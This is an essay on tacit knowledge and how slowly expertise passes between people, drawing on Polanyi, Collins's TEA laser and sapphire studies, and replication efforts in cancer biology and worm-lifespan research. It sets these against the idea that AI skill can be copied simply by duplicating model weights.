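# How slowly human expertise passes from person to person, and what that implies for AI skill transfer

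## What tacit knowledge is and why its transfer matters for AI

Tacit knowledge is knowledge or ability that people pass on through contact and practice, and that has not been, or cannot be, put into words, formulas or diagrams. Riding a bicycle is the usual example. A cyclist who starts to tip to one side stays up by steering into a curve on that side, and the radius of the curve must be proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of tilt. Most people who can ride have never seen this rule, and Michael Polanyi (1966), who gave it in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, pointed out that nobody learns to balance by studying it.

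Polanyi (1891–1976) was a physical chemist from Budapest who turned to philosophy and social science at the University of Manchester. He explained the idea of tacit knowledge at length in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). His best-known line on it, "we can know more than we can tell", comes from *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), according to *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*, an entry in infed, an online encyclopedia of education.

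Codified knowledge, by contrast, is knowledge written down so that a reader with the right background can use it without meeting its author, such as a railway timetable or a proof in a textbook. Polanyi did not see tacit and codified knowledge as separate, because he thought all explicit knowledge depends on what the reader can already do. Someone who has never seen a car can memorise the driving manual, but still has to match its words to the pedals and then practise until they can drive without thinking of the words.

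Even a complete description of a task can fail to help someone do it. ACM Ubiquity's *Why We Don't Know Know-How* retells the story of Destin Sandlin, an expert cyclist whose welder friends built him a bicycle with a gear that turns the front wheel the opposite way to the handlebar. Sandlin understood the change, which can be described in one sentence, but he could not ride the bicycle.

Polanyi explained tacit knowledge by distinguishing what a person attends to from what the person relies on while attending. A pianist attends to the music and relies on finger movements, and may seize up if she starts watching her fingers. So people can know the small acts that make up a skill well enough to perform them but not to describe them. Recognition works in the same way, which is why medical students struggle for weeks before they can see the true shapes in an X-ray of a lung. Polanyi argued that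 teachers can still teach these skills because the pupil's own effort supplies the part that the teacher could not say, and that the pupil, once skilled, cannot say it either.

In a laboratory experiment, the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary flashed nonsense syllables at people and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon began to anticipate the shock at the right syllables, yet could not identify those syllables when asked. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, took this as striking support for tacit knowledge, but granted that people could easily observe the syllables once they knew which ones to look for. The experiment shows that a person can know something without being able to tell it, but here the experimenters could have told it, since they had the list of syllables.

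The London School of Economics paper *Tacit Knowledge* finds an ambiguity throughout Polanyi's work. He called the rules of a skill "unspecifiable", which could mean either that people can follow the rules without anyone spelling them out (the weak reading) or that nobody could ever spell them out (the strong reading). *Tacit Knowledge* suggests that Polanyi wanted both, the strong reading to impress and the weak one to retreat to. The difference matters for how fast skill can spread, because on the weak reading a patient observer might still be able to write the rules down.

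### Harry Collins's five kinds

The sociologist Harry Collins has spent much of his career watching physicists try to copy one another's experiments. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001), his study of one measurement they tried to copy, lists five kinds of knowledge that a visit to another laboratory can pass on.

1. Concealed knowledge consists of details that an expert could state but withholds, or that a journal has no room to print. A restaurant cook gives a customer the recipe for a sauce and leaves out the anchovy.
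2. Mismatched salience is the case where the expert does not know what the learner needs to hear and the learner does not know what to ask. The owner of an old car lends it to a friend who has only ever driven automatics, and neither of them brings up the clutch.
3. Ostensive knowledge is what an expert can show, point at or let someone feel, but cannot get across in words or pictures. A doctor taps a patient's chest and judges by sound and touch what lies underneath, and a student learns to do it by tapping chests at the doctor's side.
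4. Unrecognised knowledge covers things an expert does that matter to the result without the expert knowing that they matter. Collins (2000), in the working-paper version of *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, offered the varnish that Stradivarius taught his apprentices to use, whose importance (if Collins is right about it) had only just come to light.
5. Uncognised knowledge covers abilities that people have without knowing how they do it, such as forming sentences in their own language. English speakers say "a big red bus" and never "a red big bus", and few of them could give the rule.

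These kinds of knowledge differ in how easily they can be written down. All the concealed knowledge could be published if the expert were willing and the journal had the space. Collins considers it philosophically dull for that reason, though it can hold a learner up as badly as any other kind on the list. Details missed through mismatched salience are just as easy to write down once somebody has noticed them, but a new and difficult experiment has an indefinite number of variables that might matter, and an expert who tried to mention every one would never finish. Unrecognised knowledge can't be written down until scientists discover that it matters, and then it may need only a line in the instructions. Ostensive knowledge, by definition, can't be conveyed on paper, although showing it to someone in the room may take only a few seconds.

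People disagree about whether uncognised knowledge can ever be fully explained. Reductionists expect the physics and chemistry of the body and brain to explain every human ability one day, which would make uncognised knowledge just unrecognised knowledge that takes a long time to recognise. Others hold that language is irreducibly social and that no account of the brain will explain it. Collins takes no side, because either way experimenters will have to pick up such abilities from one another for the foreseeable future.

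A difficult procedure can also become routine without being written down. Collins notes that a habit can spread through a field by personal contact until everyone has it, even though nobody can yet put it into words. Alternatively, someone can build the awkward steps into a machine, so the next user only has to turn it on.

### Too hard to write, or too expensive?

Collins's definition takes in both what people cannot set out and what they simply have not. Economists have argued for decades over the proportions.

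Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter (1982), in *Skills*, a chapter of *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, place a firm's know-how in people and routines rather than in documents. Know-how here means the practical ability to make a machine, a method or the organisation itself work. They define a skill as a capacity for "a smooth sequence of coordinated behavior" that normally gets results in its usual setting. Routines are the organisation's equivalent of skills, regular ways of working that its members follow without deciding each step afresh.

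They give three reasons why so much of a skill stays unspoken. The first is pace. A tennis serve is over before a coach could talk the player through it. Slowing down helps a beginner at the piano, but learning to play a piece slowly is not enough to play it fast. The second is that skilled people often don't know why their methods work. In Polanyi's example, swimmers stay afloat partly because they never quite empty their lungs, and most of them don't know this. Skilled people also rely on conditions they have never thought about, so they can't warn a learner about them or adjust well when the conditions change. The third is that text is linear, and an author who tries to include every detail and every relation between the details produces something no reader can hold in mind.

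Tacitness is a matter of degree. Nelson and Winter think words probably convey elementary algebra better than carpentry, and carpentry better than gymnastics. They quote the psychologists Miller, Galanter and Pribram on a description of how to land an aeroplane. It can be memorised in a few minutes, but the psychologists doubted that anyone who had memorised it could land. Yet in real emergencies people have talked non-pilots down by radio. When enough depends on it, people can put into words a good deal that ordinarily goes unsaid. Nelson and Winter therefore end their discussion of tacitness by insisting that "costs matter", meaning that in practice knowledge stays tacit when articulating it costs too much.

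Cowan, David and Foray (2000) took that idea much further in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*. Kimble describes their argument in detail in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*. They set aside knowledge that nobody can articulate as "not very interesting" and concentrate on what people could articulate but have not. They say some of this knowledge only looks tacit. A research group may know its reference works so well that nobody opens them any more, so an outside observer sees no manual in use and concludes that there is none. This is a fair warning to sociologists who visit laboratories, but it has less force where outsiders have read the same literature and still fail, as happened with the sapphire measurement.

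The rest stays unwritten, on their account, because writing it has not been worth the money. The reasoning fits in one line. Let *n* be the number of people who will need the knowledge, *s* what a written version saves each of them, *F* the cost of writing it and *M* the cost of keeping it up to date. Someone will write it down when

*n* × *s* > *F* + *M*.

*F* can be large because a new field may have to invent its vocabulary before anyone can write a manual. *M* can also be large if the work keeps changing.

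Suppose writing manuals becomes cheap, for instance because software can produce them from recordings of experts at work. If Cowan and colleagues are right, much of what firms and laboratories pass on by apprenticeship should move into text, and the time a newcomer needs should fall much closer to the time it takes to read. Nelson and Winter's account also implies more manuals, but in it the term that is hard to reduce is *s*. Where the work is fast, the conditions vary and the parts depend heavily on one another, even a free manual saves learners little time, because they still have to do all the practice. On their account, cheap manuals should speed up the learning of slow, standardised procedures that can be broken into simple steps, but do very little for the tennis serve. Cases in which newcomers had full written instructions, but not the people who wrote them, are a good test of which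 account is right.

Critics of Cowan and colleagues doubt that anyone can divide knowledge into written and unwritten kinds. Nightingale (2003) attacks this binary distinction in *If Nelson and Winter are only half right about tacit knowledge*. Kimble relays Paul Duguid's objection that a reader needs a key to interpret a text, and if that key is also a text, the reader needs another key to interpret it. Kimble also cites Xerox, whose early attempts to capture its own knowledge recorded how the company thought the work should be done and ignored what staff did in practice, which later turned out to be vitally important. Duguid's regress does seem to establish that no document works for a reader who brings nothing to it, but argument alone cannot settle how much a well-prepared reader still lacks.

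### Speed, loss and cost

People who say that tacit knowledge is hard to transfer may be referring to any of three separate quantities. Speed depends on how long the learner needs before being able to do the job. Loss is the gap that remains between learner and teacher when the learning is over. The burden on the teacher is the hours or output the teacher gives up along the way.

Polanyi warns in *Personal Knowledge* that an art which falls out of use for a generation is "altogether lost", but this doesn't establish how well an art survives while people keep practising it. The LSE paper notes that skills which need long apprenticeships travel slowly, and leaves open whether they also travel poorly for that reason. Slow transfer need not be poor. A surgeon's training takes years, and a good trainee may finish it as able as the trainers. Quick transfer can be poor, as when a caretaker retires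 after an afternoon's handover and most of what they knew about the building's boiler is lost.

Even if teaching passed on skills without any loss, an economy could still run short of teachers. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) presents an economic model in which, in its basic version, a novice who works beside an expert for one period becomes exactly as skilled as that expert. Teaching is still a bottleneck, because the expert has to be there in person and can take on only so many novices. The model has equal numbers of experts and novices, so if each expert who teaches takes four novices, the most skilled quarter of experts trains the entire next generation.

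The claim at issue is that copying a trained AI model copies all its skill intact. The skill sits in the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does, and anyone who has the file can duplicate it. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel have both emphasized this. If the claim holds, copying takes almost no time, loses nothing and requires no effort from a teacher, and nobody has to put the skill into words. How big an advantage that is depends on how slow, lossy and laborious transfer between people is, which can be measured in human cases. It also depends on why that transfer is slow, since some delays come from secrecy or from nobody having written a manual, and people could shorten those without AI.

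## Two physics experiments that could not be learned from papers

### The TEA laser

In 1971 Harry Collins, then a sociology student at the University of Essex, set out to trace how physicists were learning to build a new device, the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric pressure) laser. Carbon dioxide lasers run on an electric discharge through gas. Higher pressure gives more power, but it also tends to make the discharge collapse into an arc instead of spreading evenly. The TEA laser prevents this by using discharge pulses too short for an arc to form, and sends them across the beam rather than along it to keep the voltage manageable.

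A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, had the laser running in early 1968 but kept it secret until 1970. Its equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, mostly for mirrors and for instruments that any laser laboratory would already own.

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, by asking at each one who else was working on it. He then checked his list by sending a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, looking through research grant applications and searching for papers that cited the original work. He found no others. He interviewed people at all seven laboratories, and later at the five North American laboratories through which the technique had reached Britain.

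The laser suited Collins's purpose because nobody could mistake success for failure. A working laser emitted an infrared beam strong enough to make the laboratory wall smoke, as he recalled in an interview, Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021).

Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, although several had tried. He counted twelve main transfers of information between laboratories, all through visits, phone calls or moves of staff. In four of them, somebody worked at the source laboratory for a long period, for instance as a student or visiting fellow. Every laboratory that passed on the skill had a working laser itself. Twice, interviewees described trying and failing to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built one.

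Once people had the skill, they could usually use it again quickly. Collins reports that anyone who had built the simplest version of the laser could build another in a few days, though a more advanced version might take several weeks because its parts were hard to machine. But *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique of Collins, retells a case from his later work in which a scientist who already had one working laser found it surprisingly difficult to make a second.

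### Why the copies failed

The best-known failure was caused by a wire that was too long. In a TEA laser, a large, heavy capacitor stores the charge for each pulse and delivers it through a lead to an electrode at the top of the laser. A circuit diagram shows that lead only as a line. Someone working from the diagram would naturally stand the capacitor on the bench, and would then need a long lead to reach the electrode. A longer lead has more inductance, meaning it resists sudden changes in current more strongly, and the TEA laser depends on very sudden pulses. Lasers built this way looked right but did not work. Visitors to a working laser had seen a complicated metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, and they built the frame too when they went home. In Physics Today, Collins describes the difference this made.

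Collins gave a related example in 1974. A physicist at Origin looked at another laboratory's laser and realised that it worked because of the inductance of its transformer, a part that people then thought insignificant. He could see this only because of his previous experience.

The electrodes caused the opposite problem. One design called for electrodes with a special curved surface, and the laboratory that had developed it supplied the equations for the curve and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One laboratory found the machining impossible. Another British group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked well.

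The people who knew most about these lasers did not fully understand them either. One developer told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how they worked. A British group built what it took to be an exact copy of a successful laser, could not find out why the copy failed, and gave up.

### Secrecy between rivals

Some of the difficulty was ordinary concealment. Nobody told Collins that a laboratory had refused them a visit, and nearly everyone said their own laboratory was open to visitors. But some hosts showed only part of the apparatus, and others answered only the questions they were asked, which kept information from visitors who didn't know what to ask. One scientist said he told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth".

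Physicists held back information in print as well. Collins had no doubt that they wrote the early articles almost solely to claim priority. A member of Origin told him that a published article proves that you have built the thing but is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". The group that struggled with its electrodes might have saved about six months and £2,000 if British laboratories had talked to one another.

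Most of them went instead to a government defence laboratory, which Collins calls "Grimbledon". It was so far ahead that it had little to fear from sharing, but it became harder to approach as the enquiries piled up. One of the laser's inventors lost even more time, because invitations to lectures and conferences stopped his development programme for a full year. He reckoned he had travelled 86,000 miles in that year.

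Access also depended on who knew whom. All but one of the twelve transfers built on an existing connection, such as an earlier exchange of information or a shared former workplace. In one case, a physicist had been best man at the wedding of someone in another department of the source laboratory. The one link that began with a letter to strangers looked fragile at first but grew stronger once students went to work at the source laboratory.

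The laser stayed secret for two years. Eighteen months after the announcement, seven British laboratories had one or were building one. So official secrecy delayed the technique for at least as long as most of these groups had been struggling with it.

### The quality factor of sapphire

Collins's second case took much longer. If you strike a crystal it rings, and its quality factor, or *Q*, measures how slowly the ringing dies away. The relation is

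*Q* = π × *f* × *τ*,

where *f* is the frequency of the vibration and *τ* is the time in which its amplitude falls to about 37% of where it started. The small sapphire cylinders in this case rang at around 40,000 vibrations per second. At that frequency a *Q* of 5 × 10⁷ means that *τ* is under seven minutes, and a *Q* of 4 × 10⁸ means that it is about 53 minutes.

Physicists cared about this because they wanted to detect gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space that pass through the Earth, by bouncing lasers off very still mirrors. A mirror with a high *Q* confines its own vibrations to a narrow band of frequencies, where they are less likely to drown out a signal. For about 20 years Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had been reporting values for sapphire of up to 4 × 10⁸ at room temperature. Collins found that groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow had tried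 to match this, and that until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had got above about 5 × 10⁷. (The Moscow physicist Valery Mitrofanov later gave the record as 3 × 10⁸, in a review by Mitrofanov, Chao and colleagues (2015), *Technology for the next gravitational wave detectors*.)

The experimenter hangs the crystal in a loop of thread around its middle, clamps the ends of the thread above it, pumps out the air, sets the crystal ringing with an electric field and watches the vibration fade. The trouble is that energy leaks out through everything the crystal touches. The losses add up:

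1/*Q*(measured) = 1/*Q*(crystal) + 1/*Q*(thread and clamp) + 1/*Q*(remaining air).

If the crystal has a *Q* of 4 × 10⁸ but the reading is 5 × 10⁷, only an eighth of the energy loss occurs inside the sapphire. The rest goes into the support and the air. The Western groups' low readings were probably due more to their threads and clamps than to their crystals.

Members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998. Soon afterwards a member of the Moscow team, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high *Q* reading. Checkhov returned in the summer of 1999 with another piece of sapphire, and after another week, including about 90 hours in the laboratory, the group measured a *Q* above 10⁸ in mid-June. Sapphire grown in America gave a similar result, which ruled out the suspicion that the Russians simply had special crystals. A member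 of the Glasgow team then went to Stanford and repeated the measurement there with no Russian present.

Several of the things Glasgow learned from Checkhov were simple:

- **Length of the thread.** If the thread's own natural frequency is close to the crystal's, the thread starts to vibrate and drains energy. Glasgow had been using long threads like those planned for real detectors. Checkhov used very short ones, whose natural frequencies are further apart, so that he was less likely to hit a bad length.
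- **Vacuum.** Glasgow pumped for two and a half hours before every run. Checkhov pumped for half as long, accepted a worse vacuum, and saved the best vacuum for the final measurement. This left time for many more attempts.
- **Clamping.** The clamp has to grip the thread sharply at the point where the thread enters it, but not so sharply that it cuts through. Checkhov kept making minute adjustments.
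- **Material.** Glasgow had used steel piano wire. Checkhov brought a fine Chinese silk thread, which was more forgiving of the clamp. Tungsten wire could do better still, by perhaps a factor of two, but only after somebody had polished it to just the right degree.

A fatty film between thread and crystal reduces friction, and Braginsky and two colleagues had recommended one in a book, with pork fat as the example. The Glasgow team had been using a commercial laboratory grease. Checkhov showed them how to rub lard into a thicker thread, wipe most of it off, and hang the crystal in that thread, which left a faint ring of fat on the crystal for the fine silk to sit in. Too much grease makes the crystal wobble, and too little makes the thread stick and slip. An experimenter who had just got a disappointing reading told Collins that there probably hadn't been quite enough grease, and that he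 could tell from the look of the ring.

Checkhov's other method was to run the silk across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group began using the ear and found that some people's skin worked much better than others'. According to one entry in the laboratory notebook, the group had "switched from George-grease back to Fred-grease".

### Trust before success

Anyone who fails to repeat a published result has to decide whether to keep trying, arrange a visit, give up or announce that the result is wrong. Before 1998 Western physicists had some reason to doubt the Moscow results. Nobody else had seen such values, one scientist described the Russian method to Collins as "black magic", and because of the Cold War few people in the West could judge which Russian groups were good.

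They also had reasons to persist. The claim broke no physical law, and mistakes in this experiment nearly always make the reading too low, because energy leaks out of a vibrating crystal much more easily than it leaks in. Braginsky was well known in the field, and the prominent Caltech theorist Kip Thorne supported him.

The Glasgow physicists came to believe the Russian values within days of arriving in Moscow, without seeing a high value measured. Their belief then survived a severe test. Checkhov left them a piece of Russian sapphire, and in three weeks they tried 20 different suspensions and measured nothing higher than about 2 × 10⁷. When they emailed him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and replied that this piece was not as good as he had said. Collins remarks that people would treat such a sequence almost as disproof of a paranormal claim.

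The Glasgow group had more than a good impression of Checkhov to go on when deciding whether to keep believing him. Their leader told Collins that after a week's work with someone "you either trust them or you don't", but he also described how Checkhov would say that a certain change would make the reading worse, and it did, or would modify something slightly and improve it. The group had watched him make a series of small predictions that came true. I would count that as evidence of skill, though not of any particular value of *Q*.

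The Glasgow group also learned from the visits how hard the measurement was. Earlier, if several runs in a morning gave the same *Q*, they were tempted to accept it. Checkhov would spend days making tiny changes before he believed a reading. Collins compares this to learning to ride a bicycle. Someone who expected to master it in a minute would fall off a few times and conclude that bicycles can't be ridden. He suggests that authors state, in a sentence or two, how many attempts an experiment took at first and how many it still takes. By convention they leave this out, because admitting difficulty looks like weakness.

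### How much of this was tacit?

Collins sorted the obstacles in the sapphire study using his own list of five kinds of knowledge. The laser study came long before that list, but its obstacles mostly fit it too.

| Obstacle | Kind of knowledge | Could an author have put it in print? |
|---|---|---|
| Laser: details that rivals held back | Concealed | Yes |
| Laser: length of the lead, inductance of the transformer | Unrecognised | Yes, once somebody knew that it mattered |
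| Laser: how precise the electrodes must be | Closest to mismatched salience | Yes, once somebody had tried a rough pair |
| Sapphire: short thread, poorer vacuum for trial runs | Concealed or mismatched salience | Yes |
| Sapphire: how carefully to clamp the thread | Mainly ostensive | Only in part |
| Sapphire: choice and polish of the thread | Mismatched salience, ostensive and unrecognised | The choice, but not the degree of polish |
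| Sapphire: greasing the thread | Mismatched salience, ostensive and unrecognised | The need for grease, but hardly the amount |

Collins thought uncognised knowledge played no part, because the scientists in Moscow and Glasgow already shared the same broad scientific language. The banister rail is an awkward fit because the learners there had picked up a requirement that the laser didn't have, rather than missed a detail.

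Most of these obstacles could each be described in a line of text, which supports the economists who think that people more often leave knowledge unwritten than find it impossible to write down. But a written detail helps only if the reader can tell that it matters. The Moscow group's book contained a diagram of a crystal on a very short thread, and Collins points out that a reader could easily take the shortness for a drawing convention.

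*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* makes a different objection, that if nobody knew the short lead mattered, it is odd to say anybody had knowledge of it, tacit or otherwise. The builders were just copying a design. This seems right about the word "knowledge", but it makes little difference to a laboratory whose laser won't work. Copying a whole apparatus can carry over features that neither side understands and that a writer might not think to describe.

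### How far the two cases can be trusted

In an interview, Collins said the laser study gave "a very clean result" because everyone with a working laser had spent time with people who already had one (Fetz and Collins (2018), *Cracking the Crystal in STS*). But the study covered seven British laboratories and their contacts, and Collins did not assign some to visits and others to reading. Laboratories with good connections may also have had better equipment or more experience. The evidence comes largely from interviews, and Collins warned in 1974 that scientists often forget where they got their ideas. He added that a new, experimental field was probably an unusually good place to find the effect he was looking for.

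A more serious problem is that the early papers may have been written mainly to claim priority. If so, the failures show only that people can't build a laser from a deliberately incomplete description, which is not surprising. Collins called the early articles priority claims in 1974, but in 2021 he remembered the journals as having "very good information" on how to build the laser.

One later article came closer to a fair test. It had scale drawings, photographs, instructions for making a special tool and even manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory decided to build a laser from it and first phoned the authors to check the tolerances. After the call, the laboratory changed the electrodes from aluminium to graphite and decided to have another firm machine them. Collins published before anyone knew whether the laser worked. Even so, a phone call demands much less of a teacher than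 a long visit.

Collins watched some of the sapphire work himself, but that case is harder to interpret because the piece the Glasgow group struggled with between visits turned out to be poor. Some of that failure came from the sapphire rather than the group's technique.

There is also evidence that laboratories could succeed on their own. Grimbledon and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind Origin with the more advanced laser. In July 1999, a month after Glasgow's success, an Australian group briefly reported that it had independently replicated the Russian sapphire result with tungsten wire. Contact was therefore not strictly necessary, but it saved a great deal of trial and error. Three weeks of shared work were enough for Glasgow to close a gap that had lasted about 20 years, though its physicists already had long training, and for most of those years nobody from Glasgow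 and Moscow had worked side by side.

### How a craft becomes routine

Both experiments became more routine, in the ways Collins describes. Once the Glasgow physicists had noticed the short thread, anyone could write that detail down, and the one who went to Stanford took the unspoken part of the skill there in person.

Locke, Tobar and Ivanov, at the University of Western Australia, quantified much of the sapphire craft in *Properties of a monolithic sapphire parametric transducer*. They tested a crystal on wires of different lengths, with and without grease, and cited the Moscow book for both the theory and the grease. Lengthening a clean wire from 36.5 to 37.5 millimetres raised *Q* fivefold, from 2 × 10⁷ to 10⁸. Grease raised the readings by a factor of 1.5 to 5.5, and the best greased reading was 1.5 × 10⁸. These results give readers a rough starting point, which they previously lacked.

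The laser spread further because companies began to sell it. Two Canadian firms bought rights to versions of the design, and the inventors' laboratories gave them engineers' drawings and continuing advice. One British laboratory bought a finished laser after failing to build its own. By 1974 a physicist at Essex was trying to combine everything known about TEA lasers in one stable machine for Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh (Maggs recalls the project in *A high stability TEA CO2 laser system*). People who receive a finished laser can use it without learning how to build one.

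Measuring sapphire has stayed closer to a craft. Bourhill, Ivanov and Tobar (2015), in *Precision Measurement of a low-loss Cylindrical Dumbbell-Shaped Sapphire Mechanical Oscillator*, cut their crystal into a dumbbell so that the narrow neck, where the wire holds it, would hardly move. The shape solved part of the problem, but they still had to find the best wire length by trial, with a completely new suspension for each point on their graph, because the published formula for the losses matched experiments only roughly. *CHRONOS Science Program* (2026), which sets out plans for a new detector, still lists the suspension method and surface condition among the things that determine a sapphire crystal's measured *Q*.

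## Replication failures in biology and psychology

In the laser and sapphire cases, someone eventually got the experiment to work, which showed that the people who failed earlier were missing something. A laboratory that repeats a published study and gets a different answer usually has no such evidence and has to guess why. The original researchers may have had know-how that the paper didn't convey. The published result may also have been false, or the effect may have been real but much smaller than reported.

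The repeat study may also have been too small to detect a real effect. *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science*, a 2019 report by the US National Academies, gives the example of the breast cancer drug tamoxifen. In 22 of 23 trials the result was not statistically significant, but the trials together showed that the drug cut the odds of death by 16%.

Biologists and psychologists now organise replication on a large scale, repeating studies to see whether the same results appear. A failed replication is evidence that skill passes slowly between people only if missing know-how caused the failure, so it matters how many failures have that cause.

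### Stirring, rocking and counting dead worms

*Sorting Out the FACS* (William Hines and colleagues, 2014) describes a disagreement between two expert laboratories, Mina Bissell's in Berkeley and Kornelia Polyak's in Boston. Both broke human breast tissue down into single cells and sorted them by type with a machine that reads fluorescent labels on each cell's surface. They believed they were using the same method but got different mixtures of cells. The two groups spent more than a year on the problem. They solved it only when scientists from both laboratories processed the same tissue side by side and saw that one group stirred it vigorously while the other rocked it gently for longer.

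Both ways of mixing are common, and neither group knew that the choice mattered, so the knowledge was unrecognised, in Collins's sense, rather than concealed. Finding the cause took over a year and a journey across the country, although it can be explained in one sentence. American Laboratory's *NAS Calls it Replicability; We Call it Method Transfer* treats the case as an example of method transfer, the routine industrial work of getting a test to give the same result at a second site.

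*Murine mammary stem/progenitor cell isolation* describes a similar problem with mouse tissue. Several published protocols that digest the tissue quickly freed very few of the desired cells when the researchers tried them, while a slow overnight digestion worked reliably. The paper concludes that the fast protocols are hard to repeat without every detail from the people who wrote them, not that they are wrong.

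The second case is a programme that the US National Institute on Aging set up in 2013 to test whether drugs lengthen the life of *Caenorhabditis*, a tiny worm that lives for about three weeks. Laboratories at the Buck Institute in California, Rutgers University and the University of Oregon run the tests. The measurement sounds trivial. Someone puts 50 worms on a plate, prods them with a platinum wire every so often and records which no longer respond.

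Gordon Lithgow, Monica Driscoll and Patrick Phillips, who lead the three laboratories, described the work in *Nature* in 2017. *NIA Caenorhabditis Intervention Testing Program* (Driscoll, Sedore and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail. The laboratories spent the programme's first year matching their protocols. They bought the same incubators, ordered agar from the same production lot, sterilised it in the same way and agreed on when to call a worm dead. They also discovered that they had been recording the day of death in slightly different ways and, according to *American Laboratory*, counting a worm's age from different starting points. More than a decade later, their scientists still need to talk every week to keep the experiments aligned.

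The effort worked. In *Impact of genetic background and experimental reproducibility on identifying chemical compounds*, Lucanic, Plummer and colleagues (2017) followed about 21,000 worms from 22 strains. They found no average difference in lifespan between the three laboratories, although particular strains still lived somewhat longer in one laboratory than another. In the programme's data up to 2025, differences between laboratories account for about 2% of the total variation in lifespan.

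Repeat trials within a single laboratory still disagreed, which accounts for about 15% of the variation. Lucanic and colleagues remark that repeating a test a month later could change the result as much as testing another species. In one strain, whole batches of worms either died early or lived long, with nothing in between. The team could not find the cause, though its controls suggested that it was not the investigator, the site, the batch of reagents or the overall temperature. Unexplained differences between individual worms account for a further 59%. Better teaching between laboratories won't fix a laboratory's failure to reproduce its own result from one month to the next.

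The programme also tried automating the counting. *Automated lifespan determination across Caenorhabditis strains and species reveals assay-specific effects* notes that scoring worms by hand takes training, whereas a flatbed scanner can photograph the plates every hour and software can detect which worms have moved. Scanner results were consistent across laboratories, but a dye that had reliably lengthened the worms' lives in manual tests no longer did so on the scanner. The scanner's light was affecting the dye, and a blue-light filter restored the effect. Another compound also worked in manual tests but not on the scanner, and Driscoll and colleagues have not found out why. They have gone back to scoring mainly by hand.

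In a statement from the Buck Institute, Driscoll advised researchers to record far more of what they do and journals to stop limiting the length of methods sections. This is sensible, since most of what the three laboratories had to agree on could be written down. But they had to compare results for a year to learn which details to include.

### Repeating 193 cancer experiments

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which ran from 2013 to 2020, gives a better idea of how common such cases are than two solved cases can. Its organisers chose 193 experiments to repeat from 53 influential papers published from 2010 to 2012. Expert reviewers had to approve the protocol for each experiment before laboratory work on it could begin, and the journal always invited at least one original author to take part in the review. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability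 in preclinical cancer biology*, report that the project completed 50 of the experiments, from 23 of the papers. The whole process took an average of 197 weeks, or nearly four years, including 90 weeks for the experiments themselves.

The original papers did not give enough detail for the team to write a full protocol for any of the 193 experiments. About half of the experiments needed at most some clarification, but 5% had extreme gaps. For one of these, the paper omitted the number of cells to inject into each mouse, the injection volume and method, and the days on which to take measurements.

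The team therefore wrote to the authors. They were extremely or very helpful for 41% of the experiments, and for 32% they were no help at all or never replied. Some questioned the value of replication and refused to help. Others, when asked for specifics, replied that they had used "a standard procedure". Helpfulness fell only slightly as the requests grew longer (a correlation of −0.20), so asking for too much doesn't seem to be the main reason authors didn't help. For 68% of the experiments the team could not get any of the original data, not even averages.

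Very little of this is tacit in the strict sense. The number of cells in a syringe is an ordinary fact that somebody once wrote in a notebook. It fits what Collins calls concealed knowledge or mismatched salience. One group sent the replicators results that it had left out of its paper because the journal limited supplementary figures. Another agreed to share a piece of DNA, but after more than a year the two institutions had not completed the legal agreement for sending it, so the replicators made their own.

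Of the 76 experiments the replicators started, 51 needed changes before they would run, even though experts had approved the protocols and the original materials were available in many cases. The replicators managed to make all the necessary changes in only 21 of those 51.

In one of the successes, the team injected mice with tumour cells that were supposed to glow, so it could follow the disease from outside. The mice fell ill but nothing glowed. The team selected brighter cells, ran a pilot study to find the right timing and got the experiment to work. In one of the failures, at least 80% of the cells had to take up a certain gene before the main experiment could start. The team tried new cells, new DNA and the original authors' suggestions but never reached 80%, and it stopped when costs grew too high, without having tested the original claim.

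Errington and colleagues allow for several explanations of such a breakdown. The replicators may have missed a step, the original researchers may have left one out without noticing, or the result may have depended on something nobody has identified. The method may also never have worked as the paper described. *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* lists 11 papers whose replications the project began or approved but did not finish. For four of them, the laboratory work produced no outcome.

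### Effects that shrank

The 50 completed experiments are more informative about false results. In *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021) compared 158 effects from the original experiments with the results of the repeats. For positive effects, the median effect size was 85% smaller in the repeats than in the originals. Of these positive effects, 40% met at least three of five yes-or-no criteria for successful replication.

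Missing know-how could produce this pattern if the replicators were doing everything slightly badly. In that case, they should have done better when the original laboratory supplied its materials or explained its methods well. Errington and colleagues found no strong evidence that either made a difference, though with so few experiments they could have missed a moderate effect.

There is also a selection effect. The experiments that most needed the original laboratory's skill probably tended to go unfinished, while those that were completed had passed expert review and their own intermediate checks. Missing know-how therefore probably explains the stalled experiments better than it explains the completed ones that found little.

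In *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, Kane and Kimmelman (2021) compare preclinical cancer research as a whole to a diagnostic test that picks out ideas worth trying in patients. They think the project's results suggest that this test passes many findings that aren't reproducible, but add that nobody knows how often it wrongly rejects real ones.

Sometimes the two sides agree about what happened in the laboratory but disagree about the statistics, and more bench skill would not settle the dispute. Atul Butte's group had reported that an ulcer drug shrank lung tumours in mice. The replicators got very similar measurements, but after correcting for multiple comparisons they could no longer rule out chance. Butte complained to Science News that the replicators had manufactured a failure, and Errington, who led the project, answered that the correction was necessary.

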